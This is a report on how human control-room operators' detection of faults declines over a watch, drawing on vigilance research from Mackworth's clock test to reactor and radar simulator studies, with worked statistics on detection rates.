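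The way out is to vary the size of the anomaly. An experimenter might show temperature drifts of 1, 2, 5 and 10 °C many times each and plot the share that the observer reports at each size. The result, the psychometric curve, is usually S-shaped. If x is the size of the drift, k the cut-off, σ the amount of random error in the observer's judgement, L the lapse rate and g the chance of guessing "yes" during a lapse, then:

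share reported = L × g + (1 − L) × Φ((x − k)/σ)

Φ reverses z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a share. The cut-off sets the detection curve's left-right position, and the error σ sets its steepness. Guesses raise the bottom of the curve, and lapses lower its top, because an operator who isn't looking will miss even a very large drift.

To illustrate the differences, we can imagine an operator who starts with a cut-off of 2 °C, an error of 1 °C and a lapse rate of 10 percent, and who never guesses "yes".

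| Change during the watch | No drift | 2 °C drift | 5 °C drift | 10 °C drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 2% | 45% | 90% | 90% |
| Cut-off rises to 3 °C | under 1% | 14% | 88% | 90% |
| Error doubles to 2 °C | 14% | 45% | 84% | 90% |
| Lapse rate rises to 30% | 2% | 35% | 70% | 70% |

In a test that used only 2 °C drifts, a stricter cut-off would appear to be the worst of these changes, while only the lapses would show up as a problem if all the drifts were 10 °C. For a plant, the bottom row is the most worrying if a large fault needs a response within minutes. If the fault lasts for hours, the operator will probably come out of the lapse and see it.

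McCarley and Yamani introduced the method to vigilance research in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), comparing the first and last blocks of a visual task that 99 young adults performed. Because such a task has few real signals, they used a hierarchical statistical model, which uses data from the whole group to stabilize each person's estimates.

Gyles and colleagues later used a task closer to reading instruments. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw a column of four three-digit readings and judged whether the numbers came from the normal source or from one with a different average. From the first four minutes to the last four, participants lapsed more often and guessed "yes" less often during lapses, but they also judged the average more accurately. These changes partly cancelled out, so response rates changed little. An operator's overall hit rate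 could likewise hold steady while lapses became more common.

The method depends on fitting the right curve. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a preprint on an experiment with 356 people, reanalyses an earlier study and concludes that the apparent loss of sensitivity in that study came from a wrongly specified model. The top of the curve can also mislead. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts as lapses only the errors that would remain however strong the signal was, because people can miss even the easiest item in a test if it isn't easy enough. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* reports that when observers' previous choices bias the next one, the curve can seem to level off early even though they were attending throughout.

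Researchers haven't settled on one approach. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, a recent study, still uses d′ and c as its main measures and reports that d′ fell sharply over 18 minutes in people who got no feedback. It is hard to tell from those two measures whether these people lost sensitivity or had lapses in attention.

### Why real faults cannot supply the numbers

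A record of real faults that operators caught or missed would be the most convincing evidence, but it would take too long to collect. To show with 95 percent confidence that operators detect at least 90 percent of a certain kind of fault, a manager would need 29 catches in a row. If the true detection rate were only 90 percent, the chance of catching 29 in a row would be 0.9^29, or 4.7 percent, and 29 is the smallest number that brings it below 5 percent. That would take 29 years for a fault that occurs once a year, and 145 years for the internal leak in the sample list, which occurs once in five years.

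A single miss raises the number of faults required from 29 to 46, and even an operator whose true detection rate is 95 percent has only a 23 percent chance of catching 29 in a row. Weaker claims need fewer faults, and five catches without a miss are enough to show a detection rate above one half.

Pooling different faults provides more cases sooner, but it doesn't measure how often operators notice any particular fault. The six columns imagined earlier would produce about 15 silent faults a year, or 29 in just under two years. Most would be fouled exchangers or faults that the laboratory might also catch, so a good record on these is weak evidence that operators would notice the stuck level sensor. Operators, screens and controllers also change over such periods. The log can also undercount misses. When an operator catches a drifting sensor, somebody writes it down, but if the drift reverses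 or a technician recalibrates the sensor before anyone notices, the miss may never be recorded.

Real faults are rare, so engineers can insert artificial ones into the display to see whether the operator reports them. Other measures need no fault and are quicker and less intrusive, but they don't measure detection itself.

### Substitute measures

The most common reaction-time test is the Psychomotor Vigilance Task (PVT), developed in the 1980s to measure the effects of sleep loss. For usually ten minutes or less, a person watches a screen and presses a button each time a timer starts, which happens at unpredictable moments. Researchers record the average reaction time, its variability and the share of responses slower than 500 milliseconds. They call these slow responses "lapses", though they are not quite lapses in the sense used above, since the person did respond. Klein and Feltmate note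 that even three-minute versions detect the effects of partial or total sleep loss.

Despite its name, the PVT is mainly a test of alertness, which Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) define in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* as a general readiness to respond. Vigilance is directed at a specific rare event. PVT participants know exactly where to look, and the timer is unmistakable. An operator could score well at 3 p.m. and still miss a creeping feed valve because they never opened that trend, or opened it and thought it looked normal.

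Some evidence links faster reactions to better detection. In a 1958 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, observers watched a clock-like dial for double steps while also pressing a button whenever a light flashed. On average, when they responded quickly to the light, they also detected more double steps and made fewer false reports. But they did both tasks at once, at one small display. An operator who leaves the console for a ten-minute test is no longer monitoring the plant, and the signs of a plant fault are harder to interpret than a double step.

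Questions asked during work test something closer to the job itself. A supervisor or the computer might ask which way the steam valve has moved since the start of the shift. To answer, the operator must have looked and remembered, and slow or wrong answers suggest that they hadn't. If some questions concern values that have changed and others concern values that haven't, researchers can score the answers as hits and false alarms. But each question also prompts the operator to look at that valve, which may make them far more likely to spot a drift. In simulators, researchers can freeze and blank the screens before asking so that nobody can look up the answer, but this is hardly possible in a running plant. Asking whether the operator's mind was on the task just then gives a rough measure of lapses, if they answer honestly.

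Eye tracking records where operators look without interrupting them, and it can set an upper limit on how often they notice a fault. If an operator opens the steam trend in only half of the shifts when they need to check it, they can't notice fouling from that trend in more than half of those shifts. Eye tracking can't set a lower limit, because people look at things without taking them in, just as Bainbridge warned that operators write down numbers without noticing what they are. The upper limit holds only for faults that the operator could notice in just one place. A leak, for example, might show up in two flows, a valve position or a call from a field operator.

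Sensors may allow continuous measurement. In *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, a University of Washington dissertation, Prendez (2026) notes that hit rates and response times can be analyzed only after the fact, and looks for signals that could give earlier warning. In the healthcare studies, the useful physiological signals were heart rate, skin conductance, skin temperature and eye movements, which worked best when combined with information about sleep and surroundings. Prendez scored models using these signals by their errors in milliseconds on the PVT and in seconds on a task of reading heart traces. The models are good candidates for predicting when someone will be slow, which is different from predicting whether that person will notice a fault.

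Sleepiness ratings are the easiest measure to collect. The operator picks a number on a scale, such as the nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from extremely alert to fighting sleep. Operators may misjudge how sleepy they are, or understate it if they think a high rating will get them into trouble.

| Measure | What it captures | What it does not capture | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
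| PVT | Speed and steadiness of response to an obvious signal | Where the operator looks, what they understand, how readily they report | Alertness |
| Questions about the plant | Whether the operator has current information | Whether they would have noticed without the question | Detection, in part |
| Questions about attention | Lapses that the operator is aware of | Sensitivity and criterion | Lapses |
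| Eye tracking | Whether and when the operator looked at the relevant display | Whether they understood it or would report it | Detection, as an upper limit; some alertness |
| Sleepiness ratings | How sleepy the operator feels | Sleepiness they misjudge or hide, and everything else | Alertness |

A poor result on an alertness measure is a reason to lower the estimate for every fault, including those that set off a horn, because a sleeping operator may not respond even to the horn. A good result only removes one reason for missing a fault. It is least informative about complacency, since an operator who trusts the AI controller too much can be wide awake and answer the PVT's timer in a quarter of a second without having looked at the column's feed valve all week.

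## How far detection falls during a watch, and why

An operator's chance of noticing a fault may also depend on how long they have been watching when it appears. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s, mostly by having volunteers watch simple displays for an hour or two. They agree that people usually report fewer signals as a watch goes on, but disagree about why. People may become worse at telling signals from normal events, more reluctant to report them, or inattentive for more of the time. Managers need to know the cause to judge whether a loss measured on a fast laboratory display is likely to occur at a slow console.

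### Mackworth's clock test

Hemmerich and colleagues recount that in 1943 the Royal Air Force commissioned Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar observers were missing German submarines and how long a watch should last. On long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, the observers watched a screen for the small blips that marked U-boats. They were well trained and had every reason to do the job properly, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed.

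Mackworth built a laboratory task, the clock test, that copied the monotony of the radar screen. One person sat alone in a cabin and watched a black pointer move around a blank white dial, one small step every second. At irregular intervals the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the observer had to press a key. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* reports twelve double jumps in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* reports about twelve in half an hour. Either way, no more than one jump in a hundred was a double jump.

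Mackworth's clock was still much busier than a quiet control room. Its pointer jumped 1,920 times in 32 minutes, which is as many readings as the operator in our earlier example checks in a twelve-hour shift. Those 32 minutes included a dozen or more signals, whereas the operator meets one silent anomaly in fifty shifts.

In a two-hour watch, detection fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour. Each half-hour had about twelve signals, so this was roughly one more miss per observer. Shalev calls the decline drastic, which describes the shape of the curve better than the size of the drop. In one-hour watches, detection was also better in the first half-hour than in the second.

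Mackworth also tried several remedies. Observers who rested for half an hour after a half-hour watch did as well when they resumed as they had at the start. Others watched for two hours while waiting for instructions by telephone. They did worse overall, and waiting for the call seems to have taken some of their attention. The only call came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, and detection rose sharply. The improvement lasted about half an hour, according to *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*, an unsigned online summary of Mackworth's 1948 paper.

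A third group had a second display, which showed an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them in advance to be especially alert at that point and to expect more signals, but this made no difference. Klein and Feltmate conclude that urging people to pay attention had no effect, though the telephone message also urged people on, and it worked. Unlike the danger-zone instruction, it interrupted the watch. Because there was only one call, with one wording, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the encouragement from that of a ringing telephone. In a control room, a standing instruction to take special care at 4 a.m. resembles the danger-zone instruction, while a supervisor's unexpected call resembles the telephone message. The call might lose its effect if it came at the same time every night.

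Telling observers how well they were doing reduced or removed the decrement, and amphetamine improved detection for a short time. Feedback is difficult to give in a plant because no one can tell operators they missed a leak until someone finds it.

Breaks much shorter than half an hour can also help. In the 1958 experiment that paired a clock-like dial with a flashing light, one group's task stopped for 30 seconds every five minutes. In that group, detection fell much less during the watch, and responses to the light slowed much less.

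### How much of the loss is general

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and found that no single curve fit them all. The loss depended on how well people detected the signal at the start and on whether it was static, such as a spot of light, or moving, such as a clock hand. The loss for static signals was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. It was larger for moving signals, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. He did not test that explanation, but if it is right, part of the loss on Mackworth's clock came from following a pointer for two hours, which few control room operators have to do.

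Teichner found fault with the studies. Hardly any had recorded how well people detected the signal before the watch began. Many reported averages over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the steepest part of the decline. In a later review, cited in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, he wrote that at least half of the final loss occurs in the first 15 minutes. He also thought the volunteers had practised too little. At least two studies had found that practice greatly reduced misses, but most experiments gave people only one or two sessions after a short trial run. An operator with ten years at the same console has had far more practice than any of these volunteers. But Teichner, who had often been a subject himself, suspected that motivation falls with each session, so long experience may also make operators less motivated.

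More complicated displays produce less consistent results. In experiments by the psychologist Jack Adams and his associates, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours, and any source could give a signal at any moment. Detection declined little or not at all, though people missed many signals throughout. But when Jerison had people watch three displays at once, detection fell from the first signal onward. A control room looks more like Adams's task, which is reason to expect detection to fall less during a watch, but not to expect it to be high.

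### Poorer judgement or more caution

Two papers published in 1963 used signal detection theory to find out what declines during a watch, and reached opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory tested people with visual and auditory signals, in noise and in quiet, and concluded that observers grew more cautious while their sensitivity held steady. But Klein and Feltmate point out that the hit rate did not fall in this study, so there was no decrement to explain.

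Jane Mackworth and Taylor had observers watch a continuously sweeping clock hand for occasional brief pauses. The observers became less sensitive as the watch went on. This loss also appeared in a forced-choice version, in which observers had to choose between alternatives and so could not miss a signal merely by being reluctant to report it. This is strong evidence that people became worse at seeing the pauses on this task.

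Broadbent and Gregory ran another test in 1965. A light flashed every 3.5 seconds, and observers said whether each flash was brighter than usual and whether they were sure. Sensitivity again held steady. They suggested that Mackworth and Taylor had found a loss because their task required difficult adjustments of the eye. Klein and Feltmate find this unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor saw the same loss on easy and hard versions of the task.

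Speed was a better explanation. Jane Mackworth later tested people on detecting occasional brighter flashes and found that sensitivity fell when flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. She also found that sensitivity fell with the sweeping hand but not with Norman Mackworth's jumping pointer. So the decline on the jumping-pointer task, which made the vigilance decrement famous, may mostly reflect people becoming more reluctant to press the key, or not attending to the dial.

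In 1977 Swets reviewed about 30 newer studies, around half of them in industry. They consistently found that observers' criterion for reporting a signal became stricter during the watch, which often explained the whole fall in hits. Where sensitivity fell by a statistically significant amount, it fell by about 20 percent. For the operator in the earlier example, a 20 percent loss would lower d′ from 2.93 to 2.34. If their criterion stayed the same, their hit rate would drop from 0.90 to about 0.76. A stricter criterion would lower it further.

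Caution also grows more when signals are rare. In a 1969 experiment, Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds, with one disc slightly larger in between 2 and 36 percent of the rows. Sensitivity did not change during the task, but the criterion rose a little, and more for people who saw fewer signals. Nobody has measured how strict the criterion becomes when the signal rate is one in 96,000.

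### Fast events and remembered standards

In 1979, Raja Parasuraman proposed a rule in *Science* for when sensitivity falls. He distinguished simultaneous vigilance tasks from successive ones. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the judgement is present at once, as when a screen shows a pressure beside its normal range. In a successive task, the observer compares each event with a standard held in memory, as when a screen shows only the pressure and the operator has to remember the normal range.

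His listeners heard either 15 or 30 sounds a minute for three 15-minute blocks. In the simultaneous task, each sound was a burst of noise and the signal was a tone inside it. In the successive task, each sound was a tone, and the signal was a slightly louder one. Signals came about once a minute at the slow rate and twice at the fast rate, so each sound was equally likely to be a signal at both rates. The listeners rated every sound on a four-point confidence scale, which let Parasuraman estimate d′ without relying on a single cut-off.

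Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations, as they would if listeners grew more cautious. Sensitivity fell only when the sounds came fast and listeners had to compare them with a remembered loudness (a successive task). Parasuraman found the same pattern when he sorted earlier studies. Only fast successive tasks reduced sensitivity, and not all of them did. In an earlier version of the analysis, the dividing line between slow and fast was 24 events a minute.

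By this rule, monitoring a quiet console is a successive task at a slow rate. Forty readings every 15 minutes is fewer than three a minute. An operator who hurried through a tour in two minutes would briefly reach 20 a minute, just below the threshold, and then have no new readings to judge for 13 minutes. Parasuraman's work therefore suggests that operators will become slower to report anomalies during a watch but no worse at recognising them.

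### The 1995 meta-analysis

In 1995, Judi See and colleagues analyzed 42 studies that had reported a measure of sensitivity between 1980 and 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they calculated an effect size by subtracting sensitivity in the last period of the watch from sensitivity in the first and dividing the difference by a measure of random variation. A positive effect size means that sensitivity fell. The mean was 0.71, and most conditions showed some loss.

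They also distinguished sensory tasks, which involve a physical change such as a brighter light, from cognitive tasks, which involve symbols such as digits. Their results, as Klein and Feltmate reprint them, are below.

| Kind of task | Effect size with slow events (number of conditions) | Effect size with fast events (number of conditions) |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, sensory | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
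| Simultaneous, cognitive | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Successive, sensory | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Successive, cognitive | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

An operator who reads a number and compares it with a remembered normal value is doing a slow, successive, cognitive task, and only three conditions tested that kind of task. If the screen shows the normal range beside the number, the task becomes simultaneous, and only one condition tested that. Looking at the slope of a trend line is closer to a sensory task. The 22 slow sensory conditions gave effects of 0.91 and 0.38, which run contrary to Parasuraman's rule that successive tasks are more vulnerable.

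The effect of event speed also varied with the type of task. In a regression by See and colleagues, the predicted loss in successive sensory tasks rose from near zero at the slowest event rates to 1.0 at the fastest. In successive cognitive tasks, the loss was slightly smaller at faster rates. An operator reading numbers may therefore become less accurate even when events are slow, although eight conditions are too few to settle this.

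The effect sizes are hard to convert into a number of missed faults. An effect of 0.71 does not mean that d′ fell by 0.71, because the fall is divided by a measure of spread that leaves out stable differences between people. That measure is usually smaller than the ordinary spread of scores, which makes the effect larger. The cells in the table add up to 136 conditions and average about 0.64 when weighted by number of conditions, so the published mean of 0.71 probably used other weights.

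See and colleagues concluded that a real loss of sensitivity is much more common than researchers had believed, but their method could not rule out that rare false alarms or increasing lapses had produced some of that loss. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani's psychometric curves gave strong evidence that sensitivity fell while caution and lapses increased. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, later studies using the same method found reliable increases only in caution and lapses. In Gyles and colleagues' instrument-reading task, judgement even improved.

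In a quiet control room, detection therefore probably falls because operators' attention lapses and they become more cautious about reporting anomalies. An operator who judges three readings a minute has plenty of time to think about something else, and one who finds a single silent anomaly in fifty shifts has little reason to expect the next reading to be anomalous. Operators may also get worse at telling normal readings from abnormal ones, especially when they have to compare numbers from memory, but almost all the evidence for this comes from faster tasks.

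### Rival explanations

Mackworth explained the fall in detection by treating the key press as a conditioned response, which fades if nothing rewards it. He thought the telephone call briefly removed the inhibition that had built up. This would explain why feedback helps. But Frankmann and Adams (1962), in *Theories of vigilance*, judged that the inhibition theory had too many weaknesses, and that a rival theory based on attention was too loose to serve as a model. Psychologists have proposed many more theories since, and most of them draw on five ideas that differ in what they imply for an operator's workload.

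One explanation is that monotony lowers arousal, the general state of being awake and ready to react. The best evidence for this comes from stimulants. Amphetamine helped Mackworth's observers, nicotine, amphetamine and caffeine each reversed the decrement in two-year-old rats, and caffeine reduced a similar decline in jumping spiders. People also report feeling sleepier after a vigil, and in one study their fatigue ratings rose by 120 percent in 40 minutes. However, a drug can improve detection without correcting the original cause of the decline. Physical measurements also fit the explanation poorly. Marianne Frankenhaeuser and her colleagues found raised levels of adrenaline and noradrenaline during a three-hour vigilance task, which indicate stress more than drowsiness. Martin (2022), in *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, found that worsening performance showed up in how the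 pupils responded to the task but not in their baseline size, which researchers often use to track arousal. The psychologist Michael Posner suggested that the cause could depend on the task, with rapid events wearing down the response to that kind of event and slow ones reducing general alertness. If so, low arousal may matter more in a control room than in most laboratories.

Joel Warm, Parasuraman and others argued that watching is hard work because it uses up a limited supply of mental resources faster than the observer can replace them. This explains why detection falls most when events come quickly and must be compared with a remembered standard, and why other demands, such as not knowing where a signal will appear, impair performance more on successive tasks than on simultaneous ones. People generally rate the workload of vigilance tasks higher than that of mental arithmetic or grammatical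 reasoning, with mental demand and frustration contributing most. In an experiment with a schedule close to a plant's, Warm and colleagues had volunteers work three 12-hour days in a row, with four one-hour vigilance tasks a day between spells of data entry. The volunteers became more drowsy and strained over each day and over the three days, most of all when the vigilance task was successive and the data entry heavy.

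The main difficulty for the resource theory is that nobody measures the resources directly. Researchers infer a shortage from the fall in detection, then use the shortage to explain the fall. Mackworth's telephone call is also hard for the theory to explain. If an hour's watching had used up the observers' resources, a message to try harder should not have restored them at once, unless the observers had been keeping some in reserve.

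A third group of researchers blames mindlessness, in which a task becomes so routine that people do it without thinking. Ian Robertson and colleagues based a test on this idea. Digits appear in a steady stream, and the person presses a button for every digit except one, such as 3. People who made more errors on the test also reported more everyday slips of attention, and patients with brain injuries made more errors than healthy people. Rebecca Grier and colleagues (2003) compared a conventional vigilance task with one of Robertson's kind. Detection declined on both, and people found them equally demanding and stressful, which would be unexpected if they were working without thinking. More recently, Bedi and colleagues also concluded that errors on Robertson's test come with a strong readiness to press the button, and that its digits are too easy to tell apart for a good test of sustained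 attention.

The related idea of mind wandering avoids some of these objections, because someone can think hard about something unrelated to the display. It also fits the evidence for lapses. But people can also lapse because they are falling asleep or looking at the wrong screen, so lapses alone do not establish that their minds were wandering.

Falling expectation is the simplest explanation for growing caution. Angus Craig explained it by probability matching, in which people adjust how often they respond to match how often signals occur. Before most experiments, researchers give volunteers a short practice run packed with signals. Volunteers therefore start the real watch expecting too many signals, report too many, and gradually cut back. Suppose there are 12 signals in each half-hour and a volunteer makes 16 reports in the first and 12 in the second. The ratio of reports to signals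 has dropped from 1.33 to 1, and some of the lost reports would have been hits. Craig analysed 30 published studies and found that this adjustment contributed substantially to the stricter criterion. On this view, much of the classic decrement is an effect of the practice session, and an experienced operator would show little of it.

But expectation does not explain why sensitivity falls in fast successive tasks, and it does not easily explain the effect of Mackworth's rest breaks. Half an hour away from the clock gave observers no new information about how often it double-jumped, so if they had simply learned the true rate, they should have been just as cautious when they came back.

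Lastly, people may rest on purpose. Jerison and Ronald Pickett suggested in 1963 that an observer keeps deciding whether looking at the display is worth the effort. The best evidence comes from experiments on timing by Mark Scerbo and his colleagues. When events come at regular intervals, an observer can relax until the next one is due. When Scerbo's group made the intervals irregular, people had to watch continuously, and detection got worse. This suggests the short rests had been useful, but it does not prove that people deliberately take longer ones, and the resource theory predicts the same result. Deliberate rest is also harder to believe of the wartime observers, who were hunting submarines and had strong reasons to keep watching.

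Klein and Feltmate expect that several explanations apply at once, to degrees that vary with the situation. These explanations would have different consequences at a quiet console.

| Explanation | What to expect at a quiet console | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Low arousal | The operator becomes less alert during calm periods and responds more slowly even to alarms | More to do, movement, conversation |
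| Drained resources | Little loss while events are slow, more when the operator scans many values from memory | Less load, rest, normal ranges on the screen |
| Mindlessness or mind wandering | Spells in which the operator misses large anomalies as well as small ones | More varied work |
| Falling expectation | Little change within a shift, but great reluctance to report from the start | More frequent signals, or feedback |
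| Deliberate resting | The operator stops watching when it seems safe, and usually catches faults that last longer than the rest | Scheduled rests while somebody else watches |

These predictions imply opposite decisions about workload. If the problem is low arousal, taking routine adjustments away from the operator makes it worse and giving them other work would help, but if the problem is drained resources, extra work would drain them faster. Under the resource theory, depletion is least concerning at the event rates of a quiet console, so the case for adding work is stronger there than for an airport baggage screener, for example.

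The kind of work still matters. Mackworth's observers did worse even when they were only waiting for the telephone, because the call had nothing to do with the dial. Studies that made the vigilance task more demanding have had mixed results. Warm and colleagues found that more mental work reduced the decrement, while Michel Loeb and colleagues found that the benefit stopped at a fairly low level of demand, beyond which detection was worse and the decrement returned. Comparing two flows every half-hour keeps an operator active and improves the chance of finding a leak, whereas spending the same time on training paperwork keeps the operator active but not looking at the plant.

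### What to assume about a watch

When an operator has to notice a brief sign unaided, a reasonable starting assumption is that detection falls by about a tenth after the first half-hour, with much of the fall in the first 15 minutes. The loss could be close to zero on a varied display and considerably larger if sensitivity falls too. Shortening a watch from two hours to one would prevent little of this loss because most of it happens early. A real break should restore detection roughly to its starting level, and an interruption may do so temporarily.

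Most of the silent faults on the operator's list last a long time. In *Decision and Stress* (1971), Broadbent concluded that detection does not decline for signals that stay on display until the observer responds. A feed valve that has been creeping open for two days is still open when the operator's attention returns. If each look at the valve has a 0.90 chance of catching the problem early in the watch and 0.76 later, two looks raise the chances to 0.99 and 0.94. This assumes the looks are independent, which is optimistic, because an operator who has blamed the valve's position on cold weather will probably do so again an hour later. Still, the chance of a miss should depend less on the time since the last break than on whether the operator looks at the valve at all and how they interpret what they see.

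The laboratory curves also provide little evidence about detection in the tenth hour of a shift, because most of the watches lasted two hours or less and a few lasted three or more. If detection kept falling by a tenth of its original level every half-hour, it would reach zero after five hours, which is very unlikely because the curves flatten. Assuming that detection stays flat for twelve hours would be just as risky, because by then the operator is also tired, may be hungry, and may be working at night.

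Even a fresh operator can be unreliable. Adams's volunteers hardly declined, but they missed many signals throughout. If an operator has a one-in-three chance of spotting a slow drift at the start of a watch, losing a tenth of that chance leaves three in ten. For that fault, a plant would learn more from checking the one-in-three figure than from measuring the decrement more precisely.

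## Checking the laboratory results against long control-room shifts

Most vigilance experiments have one person watch one simple display for a short time. A control-room operator has a room full of instruments, colleagues to talk to, years of practice and a twelve-hour shift. Some researchers have come closer to those conditions by giving volunteers a simulated reactor or radar screen to monitor, or by recording operators at work. They disagree about whether performance falls as the hours pass. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people had to notice and whether it stayed on the screen until they noticed it.

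### Four hours at a simulated reactor

In the longest of these experiments, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Thornburg and colleagues had 36 people each look after a simulated reactor for four hours. The volunteers' average age was 22.6, and none had experience of nuclear plants. Their main screen showed the reactor's four loops of pipes, pumps and valves, with an alarm panel at the top. They sat in groups of three to imitate the company of a crew, but each had a different fault to deal with, so they could not help one another.

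While nothing was happening, the volunteers did small tasks similar to an operator's. Every half-hour they copied readings from the main screen into a second one and rated their boredom, tiredness and workload. Every 20 minutes they answered a question in a chat box, of the kind a supervisor might ask. Half of them worked under "sterile" conditions, with access only to things related to the task. The other half could browse the internet, read, or use their phones and laptops.

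Each volunteer had one alarm, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 hours after the start. They had to find the right procedure in a binder and follow it step by step, which the researchers expected to take about 20 minutes. The 22 people who cleared the alarm took 51 minutes on average. The counts below are calculated from the percentages the researchers reported.

| Alarm came after | Cleared it, sterile | Cleared it, with distractions | Both groups | Time left in the session |
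|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 92% | 150 minutes |
| 2.5 hours | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 58% | 90 minutes |
| 3.5 hours | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 33% | 30 minutes |

Across all three alarm times, 77 percent of the people without distractions cleared the alarm, compared with 44 percent of those with them. Among those who cleared it, the people without distractions also took less time, 41 minutes compared with 68, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

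The design exaggerates the drop in performance, which seems much faster here than on Mackworth's clock. The session always ended after four hours, so people whose alarm came last had 30 minutes for a job that took the average successful volunteer 51. The researchers acknowledged this. The middle group also had an hour less than the first group, and some of them may have run out of time, since successful volunteers with distractions needed 68 minutes on average. The groups were also small. If the first two had been equally capable, chance would have produced a gap at least as large as 11 of 12 against 7 of 12 about 15 percent of the time.

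Training lasted only 10 to 15 minutes, and the researchers suspected that this and the confusingly worded procedures made the results more variable. The volunteers whose alarm came last had also gone three and a half hours without using what they had learned, and forgetting would look the same as boredom or fatigue in these results. A licensed operator will not forget a procedure in an afternoon, but might forget how to run a column by hand after four years without doing it.

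The greatest limitation for a manager worried about hidden faults is that an alarm announced every fault. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to a known problem, but not whether they would spot one that set off no alarm. The response is also hard to break down, because the time to clear the alarm includes noticing it, finding the right page and carrying out the steps.

The researchers judged from the direction of each person's gaze in the video recordings that volunteers spent 49 percent of the time looking only at the main screen, 7 percent dividing their attention between it and something else, and 44 percent on things unrelated to the task. People with phones and books divided their attention more often, but those without them often looked around the laboratory. How much someone had watched before the alarm did not predict how well they dealt with it, so the advantage of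 the sterile condition probably did not come from more watching. People in the middle of a film or a chapter may have been slower to switch tasks, but the experiment did not test that.

Volunteers had their eyes off the screen 44 percent of the time, which limited their chance of seeing a silent anomaly. If a pressure reading had jumped for two seconds and then returned to normal, the chance that they were looking would have been at most 56 percent. If a person who is looking notices such a jump nine times in ten, the overall chance of noticing it is about one in two. Looking away matters much less for a slow fault such as a creeping feed valve.

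### Watching one gauge closely

Researchers at the University of Central Florida adapted a commercial reactor simulator for the NRC to study how people perform common control-room tasks. Much US guidance on control-room design is based on aviation and military research. Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF)* that a pilot's decisions take from milliseconds to seconds, while events in a nuclear control room can take hours or days.

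About 150 students trained for two hours on simplified reactor panels. An experimenter then played the supervisor and asked them to check the state of a control, open or shut a valve, or watch a gauge. In the gauge task, the students watched one gauge for five minutes and clicked a button each time its level changed, which happened 60 times. They did this with four gauges, one after another, for a total of 240 changes in 20 minutes.

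Students who used a mouse and desktop screens responded correctly to 65 percent of the changes and missed 28 percent. Students who stood at a large touchscreen responded correctly to 48 percent and missed 43 percent. Some of those misses may have been failed touches, because buttons below shoulder height were hard to use. Still, the gap of 15 percentage points in misses is larger than the loss Mackworth measured after half an hour. When a plant replaces its panels, its choice of screen might therefore affect detection more than the length of its watches does.

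The students rated watching gauges as the most demanding of the three tasks, mainly because it frustrated them. In a second experiment, former operators of nuclear power plants or submarines also rated it the most demanding, with an average workload of 38 out of 100, compared with 24 for checking controls and 25 for moving valves. Experience apparently did not make close watching easy, although 38 is not a high score.

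It is less clear whether people got worse at this task with time. In *Detection Tasks In Nuclear Power Plant Operation*, Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and Mercado (2016) reported that detection declined within steps lasting only five minutes. All three also worked on the NRC report, which describes a very similar task but states that it "was not a vigilance decrement task" because 60 changes were too few to test for a decrement. The decline may be real, but these two accounts don't support much confidence in it.

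The task also has little in common with a quiet shift. Each student saw 60 changes that needed a response in five minutes. The operator imagined earlier, who meets one silent anomaly in fifty shifts, would take 3,000 shifts to see that many. The students' task is more like an emergency in which a procedure tells the operator to keep watching one gauge. For that job, a decline within five minutes would be a good reason to have two people take turns.

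### Signals that wait on a radar screen

Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone (1977), researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), wanted to know whether air traffic controllers could monitor a highly automated radar system. In *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, they had 48 male students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. The screen showed 4, 8 or 16 aircraft, each labelled with its identity, altitude and speed. Occasionally an altitude changed to 999, and the student had to press a button and point to the aircraft with a light pen.

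The researchers told the students that a 999 stood for a malfunction that the computer had not detected. Few vigilance experiments use a signal so close in meaning to a silent anomaly. The 999 stayed on the screen until the student reported it, for up to a minute. Each session had 40 signals, and the students missed one of the 1,920 shown across all sessions.

The students responded in an average of 2.5 seconds with 4 aircraft on the screen, 3.7 seconds with 8, and 7.6 seconds with 16. Only the group with 16 aircraft became slower over the two hours. Their quickest responses did not slow, but their slowest rose from an average of 17 seconds in the first half-hour to 23 in the last. The researchers took this as a sign that lapses of attention became more frequent. Electrodes around the eye showed that some students briefly closed their eyes while a signal was waiting, but these closures averaged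 about 2.4 seconds, too short to explain most of the delay.

Other researchers had used similar displays, with mixed results. In one of Adams's experiments, people watched 6 or 36 symbols for three hours. They rarely missed a signal, and their responses slowed by only about a second, whichever number they watched. But William Howell and his colleagues found that with many symbols and few signals, average response time rose from 8 to 22 seconds in 100 minutes. The slowing disappeared when signals came about twice as often. Another early critic, Elliott, noted that researchers never found a decline like Mackworth's in close simulations of radar and sonar search, and that most two-hour watches showed no fatigue effect.

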